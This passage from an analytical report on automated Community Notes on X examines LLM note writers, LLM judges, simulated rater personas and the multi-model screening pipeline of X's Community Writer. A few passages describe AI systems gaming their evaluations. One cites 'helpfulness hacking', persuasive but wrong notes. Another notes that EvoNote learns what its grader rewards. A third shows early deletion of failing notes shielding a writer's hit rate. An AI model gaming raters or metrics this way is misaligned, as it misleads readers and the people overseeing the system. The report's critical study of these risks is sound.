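| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 70.4% | 28.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 49.1% | 18.0% | 36.3% |

Across the benchmark, 12 of the 15 models beat the human pass rate of 39.4% when their sources came from the web search. That rate is easy to beat because the crowd had already rejected half of the human notes. On posts where the human note had succeeded, only six models did better. Good sources mattered a great deal. On posts where the crowd had rejected the human note, o3 did far better with its own sources than with the human writer's. Removing the varied queries lowered o3's overall score from 81% to 74%, and removing the step that ranks sources by usefulness lowered it to 72%.

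The comparison also favours the models because they wrote from the same passages that GPT-4.1 later used to check the notes, while the human writers worked from whole pages. The instructions for choosing sources closely resembled those for the relevance test. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from the design of the test.

A comparison by people gave similar results, though. Three annotators read 100 anonymous pairs of notes and preferred o3's note to the human one in 87% of them, GPT-4.1's in 77% and MedGemma-27B's in 62%. Half of these pairs also contained a human note that the crowd had rejected, and three annotators cannot show whether people with opposing views would agree on a note. But their preference does not depend on GPT-4.1's judgments or on which passages were chosen for the correctness test.

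### The Context Helpfulness Score

Another way to grade a machine-written note is to compare it with a human note on the same post. *Towards Automated Community Notes Generation with Large Vision Language Models* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for posts that pair a real photograph with a false story. Its system, ACCNote, searches for other appearances of the photograph and sorts the results by whether they support or refute the post. It then drafts a note from each group and picks the best draft.

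To grade the drafts, they devised the Context Helpfulness Score, which is the plain average of five numbers:

- for credibility, the similarity between the note's links and the human note's links;
- for clarity, the overlap in wording with the human note (ROUGE-L);
- for relevance, the similarity in meaning to the post and the human note combined;
- for "veracity", the same overlap in wording again;
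- for neutrality, 1 minus the note's sentiment, as measured by a standard program.

"Veracity" here means that a note provides important context. None of the five numbers measures whether the note is factually correct. As printed, the formula also wrongly gives hostile language a higher neutrality number, because the program's sentiment scores run from −1 for negative wording to +1 for positive wording.

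Ma and colleagues used a user study to help design the score. They recruited 100 people online, of whom 48 passed the quality checks. The study covered 20 posts with three notes each: the human one, one by GPT-5 mini with web search, and one by an open model without web search. Each participant rated the notes on ten posts. The score's rank correlation with the average ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for ROUGE-L alone. For neutrality, the correlation was only 0.25. Because they used the same ratings to guide the design and to test it, the correlation could be lower on new notes.

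Similarity to the wording of a human-written note is a poor guide to accuracy. One post claimed that a photograph showed the politician Tulsi Gabbard with Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The human-written note read, "Nancy Pelosi is pictured in the photo." ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. If a model wrongly wrote "John Kerry is pictured in the photo", it would match five of the seven words and score 0.71. ACCNote's correct sentence, "The image shows Nancy Pelosi meeting with Bashar al-Assad, not Tulsi Gabbard", matches only "Nancy Pelosi" and scores about 0.21.

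The full score rewards citations more than anything else. ACCNote raised the best open model's score from 0.364 to 0.452, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the credibility number, because the model had cited almost nothing before. The score also requires a human note for comparison, so researchers can use it to help rank note-writing systems but not to rate the first note on a new post.

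### EvoNote, and a judge that guides the writer

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, make an LLM judge part of the writing process. Their team overlaps with Wu's, and their system, EvoNote, also writes health notes. EvoNote works out which claims need checking, searches the web, opens pages, and writes a note or abstains. A judge reviews the whole record, including the searches, and another model turns the review into short lessons. Each lesson specifies a type of post, an action and the stage at which to take it. For example, if a post uses an anecdote to suggest that a treatment causes harm, EvoNote should look for broader data before it writes. For each new step, EvoNote retrieves the four lessons whose descriptions best match the situation. The underlying model, MedGemma-27B, stays the same throughout.

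Fu and colleagues tested EvoNote on 1,200 posts, using captions in place of images and videos. They kept the three tests from CrowdNotes+ and added a check on length. EvoNote passed on 81.2% of posts, or 71.8% without its memory of lessons. CrowdNotes+ passed on 64.9% with the same underlying model. GPT-4.1 with web search passed on only 26.9%, largely because 59% of its notes were too long for X. The human notes passed 38.3% of the time, but here too the crowd had rejected half of them.

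A second measure compares each machine note with the human note. If only one of them passes the tests, that note wins. Otherwise GPT-4.1, which sees the post but not the sources, compares the two notes and picks the one that is more understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy. EvoNote won 89.6% of these comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

The judge inside EvoNote uses those same four qualities for its feedback, so the win rate is a weak test. "Usable" means that a note suggests a safe next step, and "meaningful" means that it explains why the correction matters. Of the lessons EvoNote stored about writing, 31% were to add a safe next step and 25% were to add practical implications. A system that learns to include what the grader rewards will win more often, whether or not its notes become more accurate. The effect on the win rate is probably small, since EvoNote without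 its memory already won 84.3% of the time. The nine-point gain on the three tests is better evidence that the lessons help, because those tests use different criteria.

Fu and colleagues audited the GPT-4.1 comparisons twice, each time with three people and 100 pairs of notes. In the first audit, people saw the judge's decisions and reasons, and the majority accepted 98 of the decisions. In the second, people saw new pairs without the judge's answers or the writers' identities, and the majority made the same choice as the judge on 91. The gap suggests that a judge looks somewhat better than it is when people see its reasoning, as they did in Wu and colleagues' audit.

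The judge agreed with people on 91 of the 100 pairs, but a rule that always chose EvoNote's note would have agreed with them on 95. In all nine disagreements, the judge chose the human note and people chose EvoNote's, so the judge showed no bias towards EvoNote. But people preferred only five of the 14 human notes that the judge preferred. People also compared the notes on the same four qualities as the judge, none of which requires opening a source.

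Fu and colleagues then ran EvoNote on 300 recent posts whose human notes were still at Needs More Ratings. Its notes passed the tests for 82% of the posts. In the main experiment, it had taken less than two minutes per note, though its notes would still have to wait for human ratings. The 300 posts had no crowd verdict, so the 82% depends entirely on the automated judges. Fu and colleagues warn that a system that learns from its own work can reinforce its errors. If the judge approves a note that misreads a study, the lesson from that note goes into the memory and can affect later notes on similar claims.

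## Can simulated raters stand in for people who disagree?

HealthJudge and the other judges so far return one verdict for each note. The bridging algorithm can't work from one verdict, because a note's score depends on who likes it as well as on how many do. Take the simplified version of the algorithm again, with an overall average of 0.2 and raters at either +1 or −1. If a share *a* of the raters on one side approve of a note, and a share *b* on the other side, the same two equations as before give

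*h* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − 0.2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/2.

Correctly predicting that 90% of raters will approve of the linked gas-stove note isn't enough to predict whether it will be shown. The note scores 0.3 and stays hidden if the 10% of raters who don't approve make up one entire side, but it scores 0.7 and appears under the post if 90% of each side approves.

To run the algorithm before people have rated the notes, a developer has to simulate the ratings of individual raters. One method trains a model on real contributors' past ratings to predict their next ones. The other describes a person to a language model and asks it to rate notes as that person would.

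### Learned raters and the Supernotes jury

Many posts attract several notes, none of which wins enough support. De, Bakker and colleagues report in *Supernotes* that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one shown. Their system uses a language model to write many candidate notes that combine those already proposed on a post. A simulated jury then scores the candidates, and the system keeps the one most likely to win support from people with different views.

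Ordinary matrix factorisation can't score these candidates because nobody has rated them yet. De and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on 2.1 million real ratings to predict how a given contributor would grade a given note. Such a model needs the text of the post and the note, plus some description of the rater. The bridging algorithm's leniency and viewpoint factor could provide that description. The text makes up for the missing ratings, and the description of the rater lets the model predict different grades from different people for the same note.

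The jury is a sample of contributors. For each contributor, the model estimates how likely they are to give each grade, and the system draws one grade at random using those probabilities. The bridging algorithm treats these grades as if people had given them.

Taking each juror's most likely grade, though simpler, would distort the result. Suppose the model gives every juror on one side a 60% chance of approving of a note, and every juror on the other side a 55% chance. "Helpful" is the most likely grade for all of them, so the jury would be unanimous and the note would score 0.8. With sampled grades, about 60% and 55% approve, and the note scores about 0.375, just below the threshold of 0.40. Using the most likely grades can also lower a score. If the chances are 90% and 40%, those grades split the jury by side and give 0.3, while sampling gives 0.45 and the note passes. Sampling preserves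 the uncertainty in the predictions but adds some noise. With 50 jurors on each side, the 0.375 note would pass by chance about three times in ten, so it makes sense to draw several juries and average their scores.

According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), 59.6% of all ratings in X's data are "helpful", so a model that always predicted "helpful" would be right about 60% of the time. Accuracy on individual ratings is also not quite the right measure, because a model can misjudge many jurors without harm if its errors cancel out within each side. But if it overestimates one side's approval by 20 percentage points, the simplified score rises by 0.1, which is enough to change the outcome for many notes.

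De and colleagues had participants compare the Supernote with the best existing note on each of 100 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time and rated Supernotes higher on qualities including helpfulness, clarity and context. In a follow-up experiment, participants found the Supernotes more helpful than a language model's plain summaries of the existing notes. Those summaries also pool everybody's facts and sources, so pooling alone can't explain the advantage.

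A majority can come mostly from one political camp, but 75.2% is high enough to limit how one-sided the preference could be. If both camps made the same number of choices and one camp always chose the Supernote, the other must have chosen it 50.4% of the time. But preferring one note to another is a weaker endorsement than rating it helpful, because a participant could think both notes unfair and still pick the less unfair one.

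The test on people was also necessary because a system that scores many candidates and keeps the winner tends to keep one that the jury has overrated. If 50 candidates all deserve a score of 0.32, and the jury's scores are typically off by 0.05 in either direction, the top candidate would score about 0.43 on average and would seem to pass. Running the bridging algorithm on the simulated votes does not remove this error, because those votes are its only information about the note.

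These errors do little harm when the jury only decides which draft to propose. If it picks badly, people see a weaker note and reject it. Miller and colleagues state that human raters still evaluate all machine-written notes on X. The same errors would matter far more if simulated votes determined a note's status.

### Prompted personas

A developer without millions of ratings can instead write a persona, a short description of a real or imaginary person for the language model to act out. *Towards Multi-Agent-Simulation-Based Community Note Evaluation* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents MultiCom, which combines this method with rating data. According to PulseAugur's summary, *New multi-agent framework enhances social media fact-checking accuracy*, MultiCom sorts contributors into clusters and uses personas to represent the different kinds of rater. Each agent, a copy of the language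 model with its own persona, gives a structured judgement of the note with reasons and a level of confidence. Another algorithm then combines these judgements with the votes that real people have already cast.

On ComRate, a large dataset the team built from X's data, MultiCom's average accuracy was 84.7%, better than the methods they compared it with. Whether that is impressive depends on how many of the notes had reached a verdict. Answering Needs More Ratings for every note written up to January 2025 would have been right 87.7% of the time, but guessing would do much worse than 84.7% on notes that had reached a verdict. Some of MultiCom's accuracy also comes from the real votes, since a simple majority of them usually reproduces a settled verdict. The agents' contribution is therefore the difference between MultiCom's accuracy with them and its accuracy with the same human votes alone,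 and should be largest for notes with only a handful of votes.

Basing simulated raters on clusters of contributors has an advantage over basing them on age, sex and party, because the bridging algorithm uses only how people rate notes, and two Republicans of the same age may rate them quite differently. But the language model still has to predict from a description of a cluster how its members would react to a new note, and research on personas gives reasons to doubt that it can.

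### Fifty agents and one opinion

Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, built a crowd entirely from 50 simulated agents, which judged whether claims were true but did not rate notes. Each agent received the profile of a real participant in an earlier experiment: age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, party, and views on climate policy and a border wall. Of the 50, 26 were Democrats, 13 were Republicans and 11 were independents.

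The agents judged 70 political and social claims from 2022, with ten agents to each claim. Each agent chose one web page from a list of evidence and read GPT-4o's summary of it. The agent then graded the claim on seven qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and lack of bias, and placed it on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Costabile and colleagues averaged the ten grades to get the crowd's verdict, then compared it with the verdicts of expert fact-checkers and the human crowd from the earlier experiment.

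When Costabile and colleagues reduced the scale to true or false, agents running on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) matched the experts on 67 of the 70 claims, and the human crowd did so on 62. That five-claim lead is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that agent crowds outperform human ones. Even if the Llama agents got every claim right that the people did, plus five more, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Agents running on Mistral got 63 right, and those on Gemma 2 got 62, the same as the people. The claims were also older than the models, so the training data may have included published fact-checks of them.

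The agents differed from people much more clearly in how much they agreed with one another. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The figures for a single rater are averages of the published accuracies for men and women, weighted by the number of each.

| Crowd | Accuracy of a single rater | Accuracy of the crowd | Agreement within the crowd |
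|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 agents | 93% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 agents | 88% | 89% | 0.93 |
| Mistral agents | 88% | 90% | 0.85 |
| People | 72% | 89% | 0.15 |

Judging as a crowd raised people's accuracy by 17 points and the agents' by between one and three. If ten raters are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 92% of the time, which is not far above what the people achieved. Ten independent raters at 88% would be right more than 99% of the time. Ten Gemma agents together were right only 89% of the time, barely more accurate than a single agent, because when one was wrong, the others usually were too. No real crowd would reach 99%, since some claims are hard for everybody.

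Costabile and colleagues found that the agents' accuracy did not differ significantly by their personas' party, age, gender, education or ethnicity, whereas human accuracy did vary with some of these traits. Democratic and Republican agents could be equally accurate but make opposite mistakes, each being too hard on a different set of claims, but the agents agreed too often for much of this to have happened. The study's setup may have made the agents more alike. The instructions asked each agent to use its background but also to be objective, and all agents that chose the same web page read the same summary.

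Costabile and colleagues call the lack of variation a fundamental limitation for imitating people and a possible strength for fact-checking. Both can be true because the tasks differ. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who is asking, so agents of every party ought to reach the same answer. But a bridging algorithm uses the disagreement between raters. If the simulated opponents of a one-sided note also approve of it because they are the same model as its supporters, its score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the algorithm treats one model's opinion as agreement between opposing sides.

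### Do better personas help?

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that giving the personas more detail often makes matters worse. As the descriptions grew richer, the personas became harder to tell apart, both in the models' internal representations and in their behaviour, and they did not reproduce the disagreements between human subgroups. Some combinations of attributes remained stable and closer to human answers, but a developer would have to find out which ones. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that adding depth to personas made opinions more diverse, but that the gain levelled off early.

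Adding more personas doesn't make simulated raters as varied as people either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested eight language models on a personality questionnaire, moral reasoning and self-introductions. Human answers spread across the whole range of possibilities, while the models' answers clustered even when the persona profiles were detailed. Sampling more personas did not fill the gaps between clusters, and fine-tuning a model to play personas made the simulated population even less varied. Results also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the least varied personalities of the eight models but the most varied moral reasoning, so a good result on a personality test would not guarantee a good result on note rating.

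Xiao and colleagues also found that the models most faithful to each individual persona produced the most polarised populations. This would lead to the opposite error on notes. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other would really approve of a note, it gets a passing score of 0.45. If the agents on the second side play their part so rigidly that they all reject the note, the score falls to 0.25. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) attributes such caricatures to "stereotype completion". A persona leaves most of a person's attitudes unstated, and the model fills them in with common assumptions about that type of person. Li and Tao add that small changes in wording can shift an agent's behaviour. Their argument is about simulation in general, and they did not run an experiment on notes.

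Agents can also become more alike by talking to each other. *More Is Not More* cites earlier work in which agents drifted towards consensus by default, and in which just seeing one another's answers reduced the variety. A simulated jury should therefore vote in isolation, as Community Notes raters largely do. Deliberation also introduces other distortions. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had agents debate AI policy on behalf of individual people, and found that an agent gained influence if its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative. Most of the study's 746 participants would rather have taken part themselves, which is relevant to whether simulated votes would be legitimate.

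Almost no one has measured this kind of collapse on notes. The evidence comes from personality tests, moral questions and, in Costabile and colleagues' study, political claims. MultiCom's 84.7% is a result on notes, but it measures whether the final answer was right, and near-identical agents could get many answers right. A direct measurement would compare the spread of the agents' ratings on each note with the spread of the human ratings. Learned raters should collapse less, because their training penalizes giving everyone the same grade when people differed. They can still understate disagreement, because when a person's ratings are hard to predict, a model tends to predict something close to the average.

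### Errors that all the agents share

Agents can vary in tone and opinion and still share a mistaken belief. Suppose the council's rule used to cover existing homes, and the council changed it after the language model's training ended. Every agent, whatever its persona, might then reject the accurate note as false. Human raters also make mistakes, but they read different newspapers and some of them open the link, so they are less likely to all make the same one. A thousand simulated votes could all repeat one error, and neither the number of votes nor the agreement across viewpoints would reveal it.

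It is difficult to get copies of a model to give different answers, even when that is the whole task. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had people and language models play games that rewarded either giving the same answer as another player or giving a different one, depending on the version. To make the models more varied, the researchers gave them 50 personas based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The personas brought the models closer to people, but the models still lagged significantly behind in the games that rewarded different answers. Across all pairs of agents built on different models, personas did not make the agents better at giving different answers and made them worse at giving the same one.

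Neither the games nor the claims in Costabile and colleagues' experiment involved notes, and nobody appears to have measured the errors that models share when they rate notes. *Deliberative Curation* comes close, since it proposes a voting system with safeguards for crowds of agents built on similar models. But its replay of 1,670 notes used 202,315 ratings by people, and the safeguards had nothing to correct. It tested the effect of similar voters only in a simulation, with agent types that the researchers defined.

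The evidence is better on how the bridging algorithm reacts to biased voters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* uses the real record of who rated what, covering 1,153,498 raters and 1,869,267 notes, but replaces the ratings with ones generated from each rater's leniency and viewpoint and each note's quality and slant. This let the researchers decide in advance which notes were good and then add bias. Across more than 15,000 such datasets, Mohammadi and colleagues found that the algorithm was highly sensitive to bias, and that even a small fraction of poor raters could keep helpful notes from being published. The simulated raters were partisan by design, and their bias was not the kind a language model would have. Still, the result is a warning against mixing simulated votes with real ones on the assumption that the algorithm will filter out bad ones.

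### Old ratings and new disputes

Learned raters avoid some of these problems because they start from what real people did, but they depend on people continuing to behave as before. The viewpoint factor comes from past disputes, which were largely partisan in the American data. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a contributor's partisanship often predicted judgements better than the content did, and other work in which ratings on non-political posts were much less ideological. A new dispute can also divide people differently. Restaurant owners on both sides of the old divide might reject the gas-stove note, while tenants on both sides approve of it. A jury based on the old viewpoint factors would predict the wrong split.

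X refits the bridging algorithm as real ratings come in, so the algorithm can adjust, but a simulated jury has no new data to adjust to. If the model wrongly expects opponents of the council to reject the note, simulating another thousand jurors will repeat the mistake and make the result look more certain. Li and Tao make the same point about fine-tuned agents in general, which may generalise poorly to conditions unlike their training data.

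The population of contributors also changes. Studies reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that in the programme's early years, most notes were on posts by users who seemed to lean liberal. This shifted as more contributors joined, and later research found that posts by Republicans were more likely to receive notes. A model trained on the early ratings would have learned from different people judging different posts.

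Simulated juries also leave out the decision to vote. Every simulated juror returns a grade, but a real contributor has to come across the note and care enough to rate it. Li and Tao argue that simulations often go wrong because they model people but neglect the surroundings that determine what those people see. On X, these surroundings include which notes each rater is shown and how large the post's audience is. A jury may correctly predict that both sides would approve of the gas-stove note if asked, but the note may still stay at Needs More Ratings because one side never looked at it. Leaving out the decision to vote is therefore an advantage when judging whether a note deserves to appear, but a source of error when predicting its status.

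This objection has the most evidence from actual notes of the three, though all of it is indirect. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested single verdicts on new notes, not the reactions of different people. Some notes lose their Helpful status, so early ratings don't always predict later ones, even on the same note. X's public archive would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train learned raters on all the data up to a certain month, pick a controversy that began afterwards, and compare the approval the raters predict from each side with the ratings people later gave.

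## Which automated raters already work inside X's system?

Officially, no automated rater has a vote on X. The company opened Community Notes to AI note writers in September 2025, but only people's ratings determine which notes appear under posts. A few months earlier, in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes rather than who writes them, so X could accept notes from language models as long as a varied group of people judged them all. Three of them work on Community Notes at X and also helped write the September 2026 paper by Miller and colleagues, which repeats the rule that people do the rating.

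The rule applies only to notes that reach the raters, and most drafts from X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, never do. It runs its drafts through several models that predict how people would receive them, and submits only the drafts that pass. Another model then rescores each submitted note as ratings come in, and the Community Writer withdraws notes that seem likely to fail. None of these models can make a note Helpful, so X is keeping to its rule, but they can stop a note before people have reached a verdict on it.

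### The entry test

An AI note writer can send notes to raters only after passing three checks on its 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links. At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, which X trained on human-written notes and their rating tags. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, the small model that predicts whether raters will find a note to the point and free of opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile for notes that people have rated Helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

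These requirements are lenient. Fifteen of the 50 trial notes have to clear the higher threshold, whereas about 40 of 50 randomly chosen Helpful notes would. Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that had started the process, 52 of which had submitted the required 50 notes. Only five of those 52 failed, all on ClaimOpinion.

Developers can also get a draft's ClaimOpinion score before submitting it. X's *Evaluate Community Notes* describes a service that takes the draft's text and a post's identification number and returns a single score. If only 20% of a program's drafts would clear the higher mark, an average of ten in 50 would succeed, and the program would probably fail. If it wrote three versions of every note and submitted the one with the best score, the chance of clearing the mark would rise to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, provided the versions varied independently. An average of about 24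 in 50 would then succeed.

The Community Writer uses ClaimOpinion in much the same way, to choose between its own drafts. This improves whatever ClaimOpinion measures. But ClaimOpinion doesn't open links, so the gas-stove note with the wrong year would probably score as well as the correct one.

### A quota that rewards good predictions

After admission, X limits how many notes a writer can submit each day. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate:

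hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all notes

X calculates the hit rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people saw. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The limit falls to five a day if three of the writer's last five notes with a verdict were Not Helpful, and to two if eight of the last ten were. A writer also can't exceed five times its recent daily average, unless that would limit it to fewer than five notes.

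Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies the quota by ten. Among human-written notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% were Not Helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. A writer with that average rate would get the minimum quota of five notes a day.

Anyone who wants to run an AI note writer on a large scale thus has a strong reason to build an automated rater, because holding back notes that people would reject or ignore raises the hit rate. Smaller projects use models as checkers too. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI note writer for posts about American elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, but DiResta still approves each note before it goes to the raters.

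### Which posts get a draft

X supplies candidate posts to AI note writers through four feeds, called Small, Large, XL and XXL. In June 2026 the Small feed had about 430 posts a day, and several users had asked for a check on each one. The XXL feed had about 24,400 posts a day. A single indirect signal could put a post there, such as a user asking Grok under the post whether it was true. The median post was about three hours old when it appeared in the XXL feed and about ten hours old in the Small feed. A writer using the XXL feed can therefore reach posts sooner, but has to sort through far more that need no note. X opens that feed only to writers with at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over 90 days.

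The Community Writer sorts the posts with the Notable Post Model, a small neural network with one hidden layer. It predicts whether a post will end up with a Helpful note from anyone. It never sees a note, so it isn't an automated rater in the strict sense, but it determines whether the other models will have anything to rate. Its inputs include:

- the post's views, likes, replies, reposts, quotes and bookmarks, also adjusted for the post's age and audience;
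- the author's followers, posting history and record of earlier notes, and whether the account is a known parody;
- the post's age, language and meaning, and whether it has pictures or video.

The team trained the model on posts from the same feeds. They recorded the inputs each time a post appeared in a feed, because a like count taken a day later would have given the model information it doesn't have when it runs.

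People can write notes on any post, including those the Notable Post Model removes, so some of the model's mistakes can be measured. The XXL feed contained 73.4% of all posts on X that had a Helpful human-written note. After the model removed 83% of the feed, that share fell to 55.8%, which means it dropped about a quarter of the feed's posts with a Helpful human note. On the XL feed, it removed 46% of the posts but only about 8% of those with a Helpful human note. The Community Writer doesn't use the model on the Small feed. These comparisons don't count posts on which a note would have succeeded but nobody wrote one.

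### Up to six drafts and four rejectors

Two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, then research each remaining post. Each can write up to three drafts, or decline if the post needs no correction or good sources are unavailable. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions. CN Grok is a version of Grok that the team trained further on what people had found helpful in notes. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model.

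Li and colleagues had proposed one way to do such training, which is to reward the language model for drafts that a simulated jury scores highly. Miller and colleagues don't specify how they rewarded CN Grok. If they used this method, simulated raters influenced the notes even before the screening began. Li and colleagues also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong.

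The best drafts go to the rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector is the fine-tuned version of Grok that predicts whether a note will become Helpful. The Community Writer collects five answers from it for each note. The cut-off varies with the feed and the Notable Post Model's score, so a note passes more easily when more users have asked for one. CN Grok, which writes the notes, and the Helpfulness Rejector come from the same family of models and were trained on the same kind of data, so they may well share the same factual errors.

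The Recent Context Rejector is a prompted model that looks for repeated mistakes. Its prompt contains the post, the draft, the Community Writer's 100 most recent Helpful notes, and 100 recent failures. Its instructions allow it to reject a draft only if the draft matches a specific pattern in the failures. The failures include notes that people rated Not Helpful and notes that the Community Writer deleted because of their early ratings. A note that was deleted because it was predicted to fail can therefore count against later notes, even though people never reached a verdict on it.

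Posts with pictures or video also go through the Screenshot Rejector, which receives an image of the post and full-page images of the sources that the note cites. If the gas-stove post included a photograph of an official letter, and a draft note attributed it to another city, the cited page would have to contain exactly the same letter. This check addresses two weaknesses of the judges described earlier, since text-only raters can't see the media and CrowdNotes+ checks only one passage from each source.

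A draft that fails the screenshot check gets three more checks and must pass all of them. If the model passes a draft with probability *p* on each check, the draft's overall chance of passing is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*³. This raises an 80% chance to 90%, but raises a 20% chance by less than one percentage point. The extra checks therefore help drafts that failed by bad luck without letting many weak ones through.

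The Revision Rejector screens the Community Writer's attempts to improve its published notes that are not yet Helpful. The system can try a revision one hour and three hours after publishing a note. A prompted model compares the two versions and gives a higher score for new claims, better sources, a stronger argument or useful cuts. The system then adjusts the score for the similarity between the two texts. In June the system drafted revisions for 35,993 posts but submitted them for only 1,363, or 3.8%.

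Miller and colleagues report separate accuracy figures only for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, not for any of the four rejectors.

### Withdrawing a note after three ratings

The Deletion Model works on notes that people have already begun to rate, and it uses the ratings, not the note's text. Its inputs are the numbers of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" ratings and of each rating tag. X supplies these counts separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative viewpoint factors. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. It also includes combinations of inputs, so it can learn, for example, to give approval from both sides more weight than the same amount of approval from one.

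The team trained the model on past notes with known outcomes. For each note, they took up to ten snapshots of its first 30 ratings, so that the training data resembled the incomplete votes the model would be used on. The Community Writer checks for new ratings every minute. If a note has five or more ratings, the Community Writer applies a standard cut-off for deletion. If a note has three or four, it deletes the note only if the model predicts with high confidence that the note won't become Helpful.

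The bridging algorithm usually can't reach either verdict from three or four ratings, so the Deletion Model can end a vote before the algorithm could decide. Suppose the first three people to rate the accurate gas-stove note all oppose the council's rule and tick "Note not needed". The model's inputs show that all three ratings came from one side, and a well-trained model might keep the note until the other side has rated it. But if the model has learned that notes rarely recover from such a start, the Community Writer may delete the note before the council's supporters have seen it. Miller and colleagues found that the model's predictions improved as ratings accumulated, so the earliest deletions rely on its least accurate predictions. The stricter cut-off is meant to compensate.

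Deletion saves the raters' time, but it also protects the writer's daily note limit. Deleted notes still count in the total X uses to calculate the hit rate, but a note deleted early never becomes Not Helpful. Suppose 12 of a writer's last 100 notes are Helpful and four others are on track to become Not Helpful. If they do, the 100-note hit rate is 8%, which allows 36 notes a day. If the writer deletes them in time, the hit rate is 12% and the limit can rise to 110.

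### From 682,889 posts to 946 Helpful notes

Miller and colleagues paused updates to the Community Writer from June 2 to June 29, 2026, and counted how many posts remained after each stage. The table shows these counts for the XXL feed.

| Stage | Posts left | Share of the previous stage | What removed the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | – | – |
| Passed on for writing | 116,649 | 17.1% | Notable Post Model |
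| At least one draft | 76,787 | 65.8% | Mostly the writing models declining |
| At least one note submitted | 8,981 | 11.7% | ClaimOpinion's cut-off and the rejectors |
| Helpful note | 946 | 10.5% | Ratings, too few ratings, or deletion |

The system drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted nothing for 67,806 of them, or 88%. Of the posts in the feed that never got a Helpful note, only about 1% had a note that reached human raters. Models made nearly all the selections in this feed, and people rated the notes that remained. Screening was lighter in the Small feed, where more users had asked for a note and the system submitted nothing for 72% of the posts with a draft.

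The 88% is not an error rate, because nobody rated the rejected drafts and so nobody knows how many would have become Helpful. If the rejectors had no skill, the rejected drafts would have done as well as the submitted ones, and the system would have lost Helpful notes on about 7,100 posts. The rejectors are almost certainly better than that, but they rejected drafts on so many posts that if just 1.4% of those posts would have had a Helpful note, the losses would equal the 946 successes.

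Some of these posts move from the XXL feed to a smaller one as more users question them, and the Community Writer can draft new notes for them there. It also retries some very recent posts after 45 minutes. A person or another AI note writer can still propose a note after a draft is rejected. Human writers abandon drafts too, but none abandons tens of thousands in a month.

Sending every draft to human raters would have required many more ratings. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts across all its feeds, and these notes received 22% of the ratings on X. If the rejected notes from the XXL feed had attracted ratings at the same rate, they would have taken up another 37% of all ratings that month. Li and colleagues had warned of this kind of overload, and some filter is necessary.

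X could test whether this filter is a good one by having the Community Writer submit a random 2% of its rejected drafts and comparing their ratings with the rejectors' predictions. This would add only about 50 notes a day from the XXL feed. The Community Writer already selects a random 10% of posts on which it can submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok note if both have passed. Miller and colleagues don't report a similar test on rejected drafts.

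Such a test would measure how well the rejectors predict the crowd, but an accurate draft can still fail with the crowd. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the results were updating. The news agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the rumour. People and AI note writers proposed notes, but none passed the rating process. A perfect predictor of Helpful status would have blocked all of those notes, including the accurate ones. That would have saved the raters' time without affecting ordinary readers, who never saw the notes. But contributors would also have lost the chance to see the corrections, and to agree on one despite the model's prediction.

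### How much the Community Writer produces

Across all feeds in June, the Community Writer produced 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of the notes that became Helpful. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as everyone else's, and that each received about two-fifths as many ratings. The Deletion Model accounts for some of the difference in ratings, because a deleted note can't receive more. Of the ratings on Community Writer notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by top writers.

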